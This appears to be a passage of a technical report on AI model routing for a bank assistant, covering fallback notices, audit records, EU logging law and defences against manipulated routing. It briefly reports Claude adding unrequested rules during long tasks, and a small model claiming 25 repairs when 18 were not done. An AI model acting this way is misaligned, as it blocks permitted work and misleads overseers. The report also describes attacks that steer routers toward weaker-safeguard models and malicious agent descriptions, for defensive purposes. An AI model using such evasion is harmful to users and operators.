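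Researchers need the same information to repeat each other's work. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Visible switches at least let testers count the affected prompts and describe what they tested. For example, *Behold Mythos!*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports a score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for "Claude Fable 5 set to max effort with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8". If Fable had instead been weakened secretly, the testers would have recorded its poor answers as the best it could do. Labelling each answer doesn't fully solve the problem, because the classifiers change over time. A biology test run in July and repeated in late August could get answers from a different mix of models under the same name.

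Secrecy can also damage trust after it ends. In November 2026, users again complained that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects. In Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic ante quejas* (2026), Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denies that the company trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributes part of the trouble to excessive caution, in which Claude makes up extra rules during a long task and keeps them after they stop being useful. He may well be right, and the complaints don't establish that a hidden safeguard was still running. But after the events of June, users had reason to suspect one, and they can't easily check a denial.

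The main argument for secrecy is that people looking for the limits of a safeguard can use each notice to learn which side a request fell on. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for originally hiding its safeguard. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing. It could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

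This is a real drawback, but a hidden safeguard can do more harm to each user it wrongly catches. Suppose that, in a million requests, a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens 100 answers, while a broader visible one wrongly switches 800 requests to Opus. The hidden safeguard does less total harm to legitimate users only if a secretly weakened answer is less than eight times as harmful as a labelled switch. Someone who sees a notice may lose a few minutes, whereas someone who builds on bad advice can lose a week. The numbers are invented, but the visible design can clearly be better for these users even if it makes many more mistakes.

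Evidence from Fable's other safeguards also suggests that a visible classifier can withstand extensive probing. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on the cybersecurity classifiers in a bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses. Anthropic says they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that defeats the safeguard across many requests. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. These results can't show that the classifiers are secure, and they don't cover the safeguard on model development, but they weaken the claim that a safeguard has to be secret to be useful.

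A company can also make probing more expensive without hiding anything. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for the input when a classifier blocked a request before any output. By September 2026 it was charging for these requests in biology, distillation and frontier model development, while blocked cybersecurity requests remained free. Anthropic said the charges would disrupt coordinated attacks. It chose the categories with the lowest false positive rates, but legitimate users still pay when the classifier is wrong.

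A useful notice can name the general subject and the answering model without revealing the classifier's score, its threshold or the words that caused the block. Anthropic already publishes the list of restricted subjects, so naming the subject tells an attacker little. It helps an innocent user a great deal, especially when a file or search result caused the block.

The argument that notices help people probe a safeguard is weaker in a case like ChatGPT's. Most people who write about grief or loneliness aren't testing a safeguard, and OpenAI's stated aim was to support them. A badly worded notice could still do harm, because someone who has just described a bereavement may feel accused if told that a safety system has taken over. That is a reason to word the notice carefully, or to put the model's name in a small label beside the reply, but it doesn't justify telling users about the switch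 only if they ask.

The bank could tell the customer with the suspicious text message, "A different model answered this question because it involves computer security." If no model answered, the bank should say so and give its fraud team's number, because a customer whose phone may be compromised needs to talk to a person more than they need an explanation of the classifier.

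## Keeping records from which the boundary can be audited

A notice shows one customer which model answered one question. To judge whether the assistant sends requests to the right layers overall, the bank needs a route record for every request, which is a stored account of how the router decided and what happened next.

A general model working alone also has limits, but they are implicit in its behaviour. If the bank tells it not to give investment advice, it may comply, hint at a recommendation or ignore the instruction, and someone has to read the reply to find out which. A router makes a discrete choice for each request, which the bank can store as a single value, such as "investment advice". The bank can then count, sample and replay these choices, and compare them across versions.

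Counting takes the least work of these. If the complaints service normally gets 300 requests a day and gets 40 on the day after a release, staff can spot the problem before reading any messages. Sampling lets reviewers read only requests of one kind, such as those that scored just below the minimum for advice.

Stored requests save reviewers the most work when the bank compares two versions of its matcher. Suppose the bank runs 10,000 stored requests through its current matcher and a new one, and 140 change destination. The other 9,860 are as right or wrong as before, so reviewers can measure the change in accuracy by reading only the 140. If the new matcher corrects 95 of them, spoils 30 and moves 15 from one wrong destination to another, accuracy rises by 0.65 percentage points. The bank may still reject the upgrade if 12 of the 30 are requests for advice that now go to the general model.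 Upgrading a single general model would change the wording of almost every reply, so reviewers would have no short list of changes to read.

The advantage is smaller for actions, because a general model that calls a payment tool also leaves a separate record of each call. It is greatest for services such as investment advice, which may produce only text.

### Conditions for trusting the records

Every request has to pass through the router. Suppose the bank adds an "Ask about this fund" button to its mobile app that sends questions straight to the general model. Those questions have no route record, so the bank's figures leave out the requests most likely to seek advice.

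Other software must also be unable to bypass the router and call a service directly. The bank can number each routing decision and have every service refuse a call that arrives without a valid number. It can also compare the router's log with each service's log. If the payment service ran 4,212 times in a day and the router dispatched 4,205 payments, at least seven calls bypassed the router. Matching each call to its routing decision by number is better than comparing totals, because a failed dispatch and an unauthorised call would cancel out in the totals.

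The record has to name the models that ran and the actions that were completed. The bank should copy the model names from the supplier's usage record and take the list of completed actions from the code that performed them. A model's own account is less reliable. In *Logical AI OS* (Yuan, 2026), a layer of ordinary code checked whether small language models had met explicit requests, such as a word limit. In one repair experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model reported 25 items as fixed, but 18 were not.

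The bank also has to keep every version of the catalogue, rules, thresholds and models. Otherwise an auditor can't tell what "investment advice" covered on the day of the request. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, points out that the system a regulator inspects may not be the one that runs the following week. It also treats the choice of a threshold for flagging unsupported answers as a decision that somebody should justify in writing. The bank's minimum score of 0.55 for advice needs the same justification, so the version history should name the person who chose it and the test in which it caught 99% of labelled requests.

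### The route record, field by field

Here is a record for "Is the Northern fund's 0.4% charge low enough for me to buy it?"

| Field | What it holds | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | A unique number that every service receives with the request | 48213; 3 November 2026, 10:42 |
| Input | The message, the earlier turns the router used and the state of the session | The question above; no earlier turns; signed in |
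| Versions | Everything that could change the route | Catalogue 31, matcher 12, thresholds 8, rules 19 |
| Match | The chosen service, and the scores of those the router passed over | Investment advice, 0.61 against a minimum of 0.55; fund facts, 0.93 |
| Object | The customer's words and the item they refer to | "the Northern fund"; fund N-02 |
| Checks | The facts at that moment and the rule that decided the result | Income questions answered on 14 October; rule 7, allow |
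| Route | Dispatch, or the kind of stop | Dispatch |
| Handover | What the router sent to the service | The whole message; fund N-02 |
| What ran | The service, the model that the supplier named and any tools | Advice service 5.2; Claude Fable 5.1, no fallback; charges lookup |
| Reply | The text the customer saw, including notices | Stored reply 48213-A |
| Follow-up | Later complaints, corrections and decisions by staff | None |

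The other services' scores show why the router made its choice. Here, it followed layer order even though another service was a much closer match. RouteBR logs its lower-ranked services for a similar reason. The checks field has to hold the facts themselves rather than a link to the customer's file, because the file will change.

The handover field can show a fault that no other field would, such as the router dropping a customer's remark that they need the money in March.

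### Finding where an error began

Suppose a customer complains, "Your assistant told me the Northern fund was cheap, so I bought it. Nobody asked what I earn." An auditor looks up the record and checks each entry in turn until they find one that is wrong.

| What the auditor finds | Source of the error |
|---|---|
| The router chose fund facts | Match |
| The router chose investment advice, but the object is the bank's cheaper bond fund | Object |
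| The service and object are right, but the deciding rule was "allow" although the customer had answered no income questions | Rule |
| The entries are all right, but the reply compares the charge with an average from 2019 | Answer |

In the third case, the auditor should also check whether the rule or the recorded fact was wrong. If the record lists the questions as answered but the customer never answered them, the rule worked properly on false information, and rewriting the rule won't help.

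One complaint can have several causes, so the auditor shouldn't stop at the first wrong entry. Suppose the router chose fund facts when it should have chosen investment advice. The auditor can correct that entry and rerun the later checks. If the rules now stop the request until the customer answers the income questions, the match was the only fault. If they still allow it, one of the bank's rules is also faulty. This method also finds errors that have done no harm yet, such as when RouteBR chose the wrong service but a rule stopped the request anyway.

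Yuan uses "auditable" to mean that when something goes wrong, someone can find the step responsible, change it and explain what happened. Chaturvedi and colleagues, who ask for more, conclude from 122 studies that organisations often lack a named person who answers for a system, a traceable record of how it produced an output, and a defined way to correct errors and compensate people. They arrange the remedies in four layers: the origin of models and data, the logic of the application, human oversight, and governance and redress.

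The route record belongs mainly to the second of these but also helps with the others. At the bank, the catalogue's owners supply the names, and the complaints process has to supply the remedy. Chaturvedi and colleagues present their framework as a synthesis of the literature and haven't tested whether organisations that adopt it handle errors better.

### Testing which model answered

The bank's entry for the model is accurate only if its supplier tells the truth. A company that resells access to models could charge for an expensive one and secretly run a cheaper one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, May 2026, revised September) presents a test for this that requires only sending questions and reading the answers.

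The test uses questions near the limit of a model's knowledge, to which the model consistently gives an answer that other models seldom give. One example is the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, for which the stored answer from GPT-5.4 is 126°C. Easy questions don't work because most models answer them alike, and very obscure ones don't work because the same model gives a different answer each time. A wrong answer is usable if the model repeats it, because the test measures agreement with the genuine model rather than accuracy.

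The tester first has the genuine model, reached through its official service, propose such questions, and keeps those it answers consistently under different settings. The tester then asks them again and counts how often the model disagrees with its own earlier answers. From this count comes p₀, a 99% upper bound on the normal rate of disagreement. Finally, the tester sends the questions to the suspect service. If k of its n usable answers differ from the stored ones, the test calculates

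P(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀),

and flags the service if the result is below 5%.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Fang and colleagues kept 224 questions, and the model's own answers differed on 1.3% of them (about three). That makes p₀ about 4.4%. If all 224 answers are usable, the test flags a service with 16 or more mismatches (about 7%). They audited 11 resale platforms and flagged this model on three, two of which had mismatch rates of 13.4% and 43.8%.

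In controlled tests on 16 models, the method caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of the genuine models or in 28 more in September, though 44 tests without a false alarm are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. Under changes in instructions, randomness and retrieved text, it caught all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 trials. An older method, MET, wrongly flagged 29 of those 30. Testing GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model to check, cost about $0.67 once the questions were ready.

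Across all 11 resale platforms, the test flagged 12 of 42 services, and ten of those 12 were sold as Claude models. A flag means only that the answers don't fit the genuine model. The reseller may have substituted another model, added a search tool or changed the service in some other way, so Fang and colleagues call for further evidence before anyone assigns a cause. A pass doesn't prove that the service uses the genuine model either, because a reseller that recognises the questions could send just those to it. The tester can make this harder by rewording the questions and generating new ones.

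The test is also weak at detecting a reseller that switches models for only some requests. In simulations, a reseller had to redirect at least 15 to 34% of requests to a budget model, depending on the models involved, before two rounds caught it 95% of the time. For replacements of a similar class, the threshold was 22 to 55%. The subject-based switches in Claude affect a much smaller share of requests, and questions about boiling points would rarely trigger a cybersecurity classifier. The bank can therefore use this method to check a reseller, but not to find a hidden rule that applies to one subject. A customer would find the method even harder to use, because they would need to know which model the bank claims to use and get a banking assistant to answer chemistry questions.

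### What the bank can replay

An auditor may replay a request to reconstruct what happened or to predict what a new version would do. To reconstruct a decision, the auditor uses the stored output of any component that might now behave differently.

The bank can replay the permission rules exactly if it has kept the facts and the version of the rules. A matcher that the bank runs on its own machines should also give nearly the same scores if the bank has kept the model's parameters and settings. Small numerical differences between machines could still change the route of a request that scored right at a threshold.

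A model run on a supplier's machines is much less certain to give the same answer each time. In the original 16-model test, with randomness set to its minimum, the models' answers differed from their stored ones on 1.3 to 16.2% of questions, even though Fang and colleagues had selected questions with stable answers. Those questions covered facts at the edge of the models' knowledge, so the routing of a clear request about a card fee should vary less.

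The supplier may also change a model without changing its name. In tests by Fang and colleagues, all 16 models remained consistent with their earlier answers for seven weeks. At nine weeks, disagreement for one version of Qwen3.5 had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%, and they found the same shift on the official service. After 179 days, 10 of the 11 models they retested were still consistent, but disagreement for GLM-5 had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%.

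If the bank's matcher is a hosted model, the auditor can apply the old rules to the model's stored output and reproduce the route exactly, but can't prove that the model would produce that output again. To predict the effect of an upgrade, the auditor should run each request several times on both versions, because some of the 140 changed routes in the earlier example might be ordinary variation between runs. The bank can also send the hosted model a fixed set of labelled messages every week and investigate if more routes change than usual.

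### Wrong routes and sensitive text

A complete record doesn't mean that the route was right. The customer's question about what to do with £20,000 would have a consistent record even though it wrongly went to the general model. To find that error, someone has to recognise the message as a request for advice, and that review is subject to the sampling limits described earlier.

Automated checks of the records make mistakes too. On requests that depended on the structure of an answer, more than half of the violations that Yuan's first checker reported were false. Yuan had kept the answers, so he could score them again with a corrected checker, and the code layer's measured benefit fell from 58–88 additional correct answers out of 329 to 34–66. The study covers only Chinese prompts and small models from one family, but the bank should keep replies as well as verdicts so that it can correct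 its own audits.

Keeping messages and replies creates a privacy risk, because customers may mention an illness or a divorce while asking about a card fee. The bank can store the text separately, with tighter access and an earlier deletion date, and put only its reference number in the route record. After the text is deleted, auditors can still count routes and replay the rules on the stored facts, but they can't replay the match.

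Removing names and account numbers is a milder option, though careless redaction can also remove the evidence of why a request was routed as it was. If "my nephew" is deleted from "My nephew says I have to send him £400 today", the message looks like an ordinary payment, and an auditor would wonder why the router sent it to staff. Replacing "my nephew" with "a relative" would preserve the reason.

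### What EU law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow events to be recorded automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to monitoring of its operation by the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

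Only remote biometric identification systems have a list of minimum log fields. They must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change that period. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

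None of these articles mentions routing, so the Act doesn't expressly require a high-risk system to log its routing decisions. But if sending a request to the wrong service can create a risk, that risk could be very hard to identify from a log that omits the route. A provider would therefore be unwise to leave it out, although this is an inference from the purposes in Article 12. The engineering guide *Record-Keeping*, from aai-institute, links a log of individual model runs to all three purposes, including finding the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour.

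*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carried out. This is an interpretation of the law, but the practical point applies to the bank whatever the law requires. When the router hands the nephew's payment to staff, the follow-up field should identify who received it, what information they saw and what they decided.

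These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged.

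The duties apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The bank would first have to establish whether its assistant is high-risk. If it is, and the bank launches it before December 2027, replacing the router afterwards could count as a significant design change and trigger the logging duties.

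## Protecting the router against misleading input

The coverage gaps described earlier are accidental, but people can also mislead a router deliberately. A customer who wants advice without answering questions about their income has a reason to steer the request away from the advice service. A thief has a much stronger reason to avoid any service that might check the request.

The router is a natural target because it classifies text from outside the bank, and its decision determines the cost and quality of an answer and the safeguards that apply to it. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) used the term "control-plane integrity" for the requirement that hostile input not subvert a system's decisions about which models to call. They found that outsiders could steer both open-source and commercial routers.

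Misleading text can reach the router in the request, including anything the customer pastes into it, or in a tool or agent's description of itself, if the router reads that description when choosing a destination. A misleading request usually affects only one answer, but a misleading description can affect every request the router compares with it.

### Requests meant to change the route

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of harm by the attacker's goal and measures each on four routers. All four estimate which requests need an expensive model, GPT-4o, and send the rest to a cheap one, Mixtral-8x7B. The first router is a small fine-tuned classifier, the second scores each pairing of model and request, the third looks up similar past requests, and the fourth is a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters.

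The researchers set each router's threshold so that about half the requests went to each model. They then counted how many requests an attacker could redirect from one model to the other.

| Harm | Attacker's aim | Requests moved |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cost | Send easy requests to the expensive model | 41 to 99% |
| Lower quality | Send hard requests to the cheap model | 9 to 95% |
| Weaker safeguards | Send harmful requests to the model that refuses less often | 6 to 92% |

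The ranges cover all four routers and attackers who know different amounts about them. The first two rows come from school mathematics questions and the third from 250 harmful requests.

Raising costs was the attacker's easiest aim to achieve. On the router that scores pairings, the attack sent nearly every question to the better model, which raised the system's mathematics score from 38 to 57.6 out of 100. Because the answers improve, users may not notice the attack, and the operator may find out only from the bill. When the attacker aimed to lower quality instead, the system's score with the same router fell to 15.1.

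At the bank, the equivalents would be a greeting that goes to the large general model, a card question that goes to the wrong specialist, and a request for advice that misses the regulated layer. The last is the most serious, and the study doesn't measure it, because all four routers sort requests by difficulty rather than subject. The bank would have to test its own check for regulated requests against people trying to get past it.

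### Detecting manipulated requests

RerouteGuard is a filter that checks each request before it reaches the router. Zhang and colleagues tried building such a filter by training a classifier to label single requests as ordinary or manipulated. The classifier worked on open-ended questions but wrongly flagged more than 85% of ordinary questions in a mathematics set and a multiple-choice set.

Their own detector is trained to tell whether two requests are of the same kind (both ordinary or both manipulated). When a new request arrives, the detector compares it with four ordinary ones from the training data and blocks it if at least three comparisons suggest a difference. The check takes about 9 ms, while the routers took between 40 ms and 8 seconds.

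The detector classified 99 to 100% of requests correctly on four sets of questions. Zhang and colleagues also measured routing on the set of simple questions, where attacks succeeded 86 to 100% of the time without a defence and 0% with the filter. The manipulated test requests were new, but the researchers made them with the same three methods as the training examples, so the results don't show how well the detector would recognise a new method.

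Zhang and colleagues give the average false-alarm rate as below 2.5% in their introduction and below 4% in their conclusion. Even at the lower rate, most alarms can be false when manipulation is rare. Suppose 20 of the bank's 10,000 daily requests are manipulated and the detector catches all of them. At 2.5%, it also flags about 250 ordinary requests, so only about 7% of its alarms are correct. The bank shouldn't treat an alarm as proof of bad intent. It could ask the customer to rephrase the request or pass it to staff, which inconveniences an innocent customer less than a refusal.

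Other defences did much worse. One general-purpose safety filter performed about as well as guessing, and another flagged nearly all ordinary requests. Letting the four routers vote made almost no difference, because the same manipulation tended to mislead all of them. A second router may therefore catch some of the first one's accidental errors but offer little protection against errors that an attacker causes deliberately.

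Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt to the detector. Attackers who could see only the router's and detector's scores failed against all four routers. Those with full knowledge of the internals succeeded 26 to 32% of the time, compared with 86 to 99% without a detector. The bank therefore has good reason to keep its models' parameters private, and should be more cautious if it uses a router and detector that anyone can download. Detection will still miss some requests, so the bank also needs measures that work after a request is misrouted.

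### Descriptions that tools and agents supply

In many multi-agent systems, each agent joins by supplying a description of what it can do, and a language model uses these descriptions to pick an agent for each request. In *Linguistic Firewall*, Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one of the candidates is malicious.

The researchers tested routers on a pool of four ordinary agents and a malicious one that always answered wrongly. A router had no good reason to choose the malicious agent, so the share of requests sent to that agent shows how far its description misled the router. AutoGen's router, which reads descriptions, chose it for 75.3% of questions from MMLU and 67.3% from a second benchmark. The researchers' own router, ANTAP, chose it for 0.2% and 0.4%, respectively.

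ANTAP ignores descriptions and relies on tests. Before an agent joins the pool, the operator runs it on 1,000 questions in a controlled environment. Each correct answer without an unauthorised tool call counts as +1, and everything else counts as −1. For each agent i, a regression then finds the vector wᵢ that best predicts these results from the embeddings of the questions. When a request with embedding z arrives, the router calculates

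sᵢ = wᵢ · z

for every agent and picks the highest score. The description doesn't appear in this formula, so an agent can't improve its score by rewriting it.

In a separate experiment, Alsheich and colleagues varied the number of agents. The set-up differed from the first test, so the AutoGen figures aren't comparable with the 75.3% above.

| Agents in the pool | Chance of picking the malicious agent at random | Attack success, AutoGen | Attack success, ANTAP |
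|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33.89% | 3.35% |
| 5 | 20% | 24.69% | 1.26% |
| 19 | 5% | 34.85% | 0.46% |

ANTAP chooses the malicious agent less often as the pool grows, but its rate stays at about 6 to 9% of the rate for a random choice, which also falls in a larger pool. Its apparent gain in safety is therefore roughly what dilution alone would produce. With AutoGen, the attack succeeded less often than it would under random choice when there were two agents, but more than six times as often when there were 19, so a large catalogue of self-described tools is a particular risk.

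The defence depends on agents behaving in use as they did in testing. Alsheich and colleagues also tried agents that misbehave only in certain circumstances. ANTAP kept the attacks' success rate between 0.3 and 2.4% when the operator's test questions included those circumstances. When they didn't, the rate was still no higher than 4.6%, partly because the malicious agent was weak and answered only about 33% of ordinary questions correctly, against 71% for the best agent. Low accuracy would not expose a capable agent that behaved well throughout testing.

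Test results also measure a model's competence, not its scope. The bank's general model may write excellent investment advice, and a router trained on answer quality would then send it more requests for advice. Alsheich and colleagues note that the labels can encode any yes-or-no criterion, so the bank could count advice from an unregulated service as a failure. Keeping the layer order as a fixed rule would still be safer, because a learned score can be wrong.

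### Approving and versioning descriptions

The bank can make a router that reads service descriptions safer by controlling what those descriptions say. Suppose the bank adds a travel-money service from an outside supplier, who describes it as handling all questions about using a card abroad. The most-specific-first rule would give the new service precedence over card support because its scope is narrower. The supplier would in effect have set its own rank, perhaps without meaning any harm.

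The bank should write the catalogue entry itself, choose its layer and precedence, and have the router read only the approved entry. If the supplier changes its description, the router keeps using the approved version until the entry's owner accepts a new one.

A reviewer can easily miss the effect of a phrase that sounds reasonable. Before approving an entry, the owner can test it on stored requests, as with a new matcher, and read the ones that would go to a different destination. If the travel-money service takes 60 requests from card support and 40 of them are unrelated to travel, the description is too broad.

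Approval covers a tool's description but not the service behind it. A supplier can change what its tool does without changing the description, so the bank should repeat its tests of the service regularly and whenever it learns of a new release. Between tests, the bank depends partly on the supplier's honesty.

### The same minimum safeguards at every destination

Better routing can't make up for unsafe destinations. In another of Alsheich and colleagues' tests, every request was harmful and no agent was malicious, so the best a router could do was choose an agent that would refuse. ANTAP still sent more than half the requests to agents that complied. (Their table gives 54.55% and their text 64.77%, and both put AutoGen higher.)

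The RerouteGuard results allow a more exact account of what an attacker gains. Suppose a share x of harmful requests goes to the weak model, which answers a share h_w of them harmfully, and the rest go to the strong model, which does so for a share h_s. The overall rate of harmful answers is

H = x h_w + (1 − x) h_s.

If an attacker raises x by Δx, the harmful rate rises by

Δx (h_w − h_s).

In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the weak model gave harmful answers to 76% of these requests and the strong model to 10.4%. On the most affected router, the attack raised the weak model's share of requests from 50% to 96.2%. The formula predicts that harmful answers would rise from 43.2% to 73.5%, and the researchers found that they rose from 42.8% to 73.4%.

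Detecting manipulated requests reduces Δx, and giving both models equal safeguards reduces the difference between h_w and h_s. Even if the detector misses every manipulated request and Δx stays at 46.2 points, the attacker gains little when the two models are about equally safe. If safeguards brought the weak model's rate of harmful answers down to 15%, the same attack would raise the overall rate by about 2 points instead of 30. The safeguards would also reduce harmful answers when there is no attack, because half of these requests went to the weak model anyway.

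*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) reports results from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether outside text can divert an agent from its task. For GPT-4o, the strongest defence reduced the harmful rate from 47.7% to 6.8%. By contrast, a perfect choice of model for each task would have improved on the best single model by at most about two points. That gain was small partly because the best model was already nearly free of harm, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Bhatti and Vaddina recommend treating a model and its defence as one candidate. They also warn that forced routing is harmless only if the destination model is safe.

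As a minimum safeguard, the bank could check every reply for personal recommendations, whichever service wrote it. If a customer steers a request for advice to the general model and the check catches 80% of such replies, the customer gets unregulated advice one time in five instead of every time. The check should read the reply as well as the request, because a request that misled the router may also mislead a second classifier that reads only the request.

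Destinations with the same minimum safeguards can still differ. The advice service asks about income and the general model doesn't, so someone could still gain by avoiding the advice service. A fault in a shared check also affects every service at once, and equal safeguards don't prevent higher costs or poorer answers. The level of the safeguards matters too, because two equally unsafe models give an attacker no reason to switch between them but still do harm.

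### Keeping authority away from the router

A permission check in front of the payment service applies whichever route a request takes, so a misled router can't authorise a payment. In *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) similarly recommend basing the route on facts the application controls, such as the task type the calling program declares and the account type, rather than letting a user's text relax the router's rules.

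The bank can follow this only in part. It can take the customer's identity from the sign-in system and the service from a button the customer pressed. But if the customer types a question, only the text shows whether they want advice, so the router has to read it. The router should still ignore anything in the message about which rules apply.

An instruction in a model's prompt differs from a rule in code. Bhatti and Vaddina examined 520 recorded runs under four policies, such as requiring the user's confirmation or blocking network access. No attack succeeded, but no run showed that software had blocked an action. In 86 runs the agent's text referred to the policy, and the agents may have declined to act. Bhatti and Vaddina therefore favour enforcing policies outside the text that the agent reads, although they haven't tested this.

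Permission checks can't stop harmful text, and they allow any action the customer is permitted to take, even if the router misunderstood the request. A confirmation screen showing the payee and the amount helps the customer catch such misunderstandings.

### Limiting the damage from a wrong route

Besides limiting each agent's tools, the bank can give each service only the customer data it needs. A request misrouted to card support then can't produce a list of the customer's investments.

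The bank needs a separate limit to control costs. If it caps total daily spending on the large general model, an attacker can use up the allowance early and leave everyone else with lower-quality answers from the small model. A limit for each customer avoids this, unless the attacker controls many accounts, but it can also restrict a customer with an unusually long and legitimate problem.

Some requests will still be misrouted, and changes in the share of requests sent to each route can help reveal them. Elbakoury and colleagues recommend monitoring these shares along with the quality of a sample of answers graded by people. Quality alone isn't enough, because a system that sends easy requests to an expensive model may score well while wasting money.

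Overall shares are a blunt instrument, though. Suppose complaints normally make up 3% of 10,000 daily requests, or 300. If each request is independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 17.

An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off only when the count differs from 300 by more than about 51. Someone who diverts 20 complaints a day would stay well within that range, and real traffic varies more than this calculation assumes. Separate counts for each customer, supplier and catalogue version can reveal smaller changes. A shift can also have an innocent cause, such as a new product or a fault in the card system, so staff have to read some of the requests to find out what caused it.

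Retraining can make a wrong route permanent. If the bank trains its next router on the current one's routes and outcomes, somebody who sends many misleading requests could bias the new version. Elbakoury and colleagues warn that this can also happen without an attacker. A router that rarely sends a kind of request to a suitable service produces few examples of that service succeeding, so the next version learns to avoid it too. They did not observe this problem, because the systems they reviewed all trained on fixed data. The bank can reduce the risk by using only labels that people have checked, and by testing each new router on a fixed set of requests kept out of its training data.
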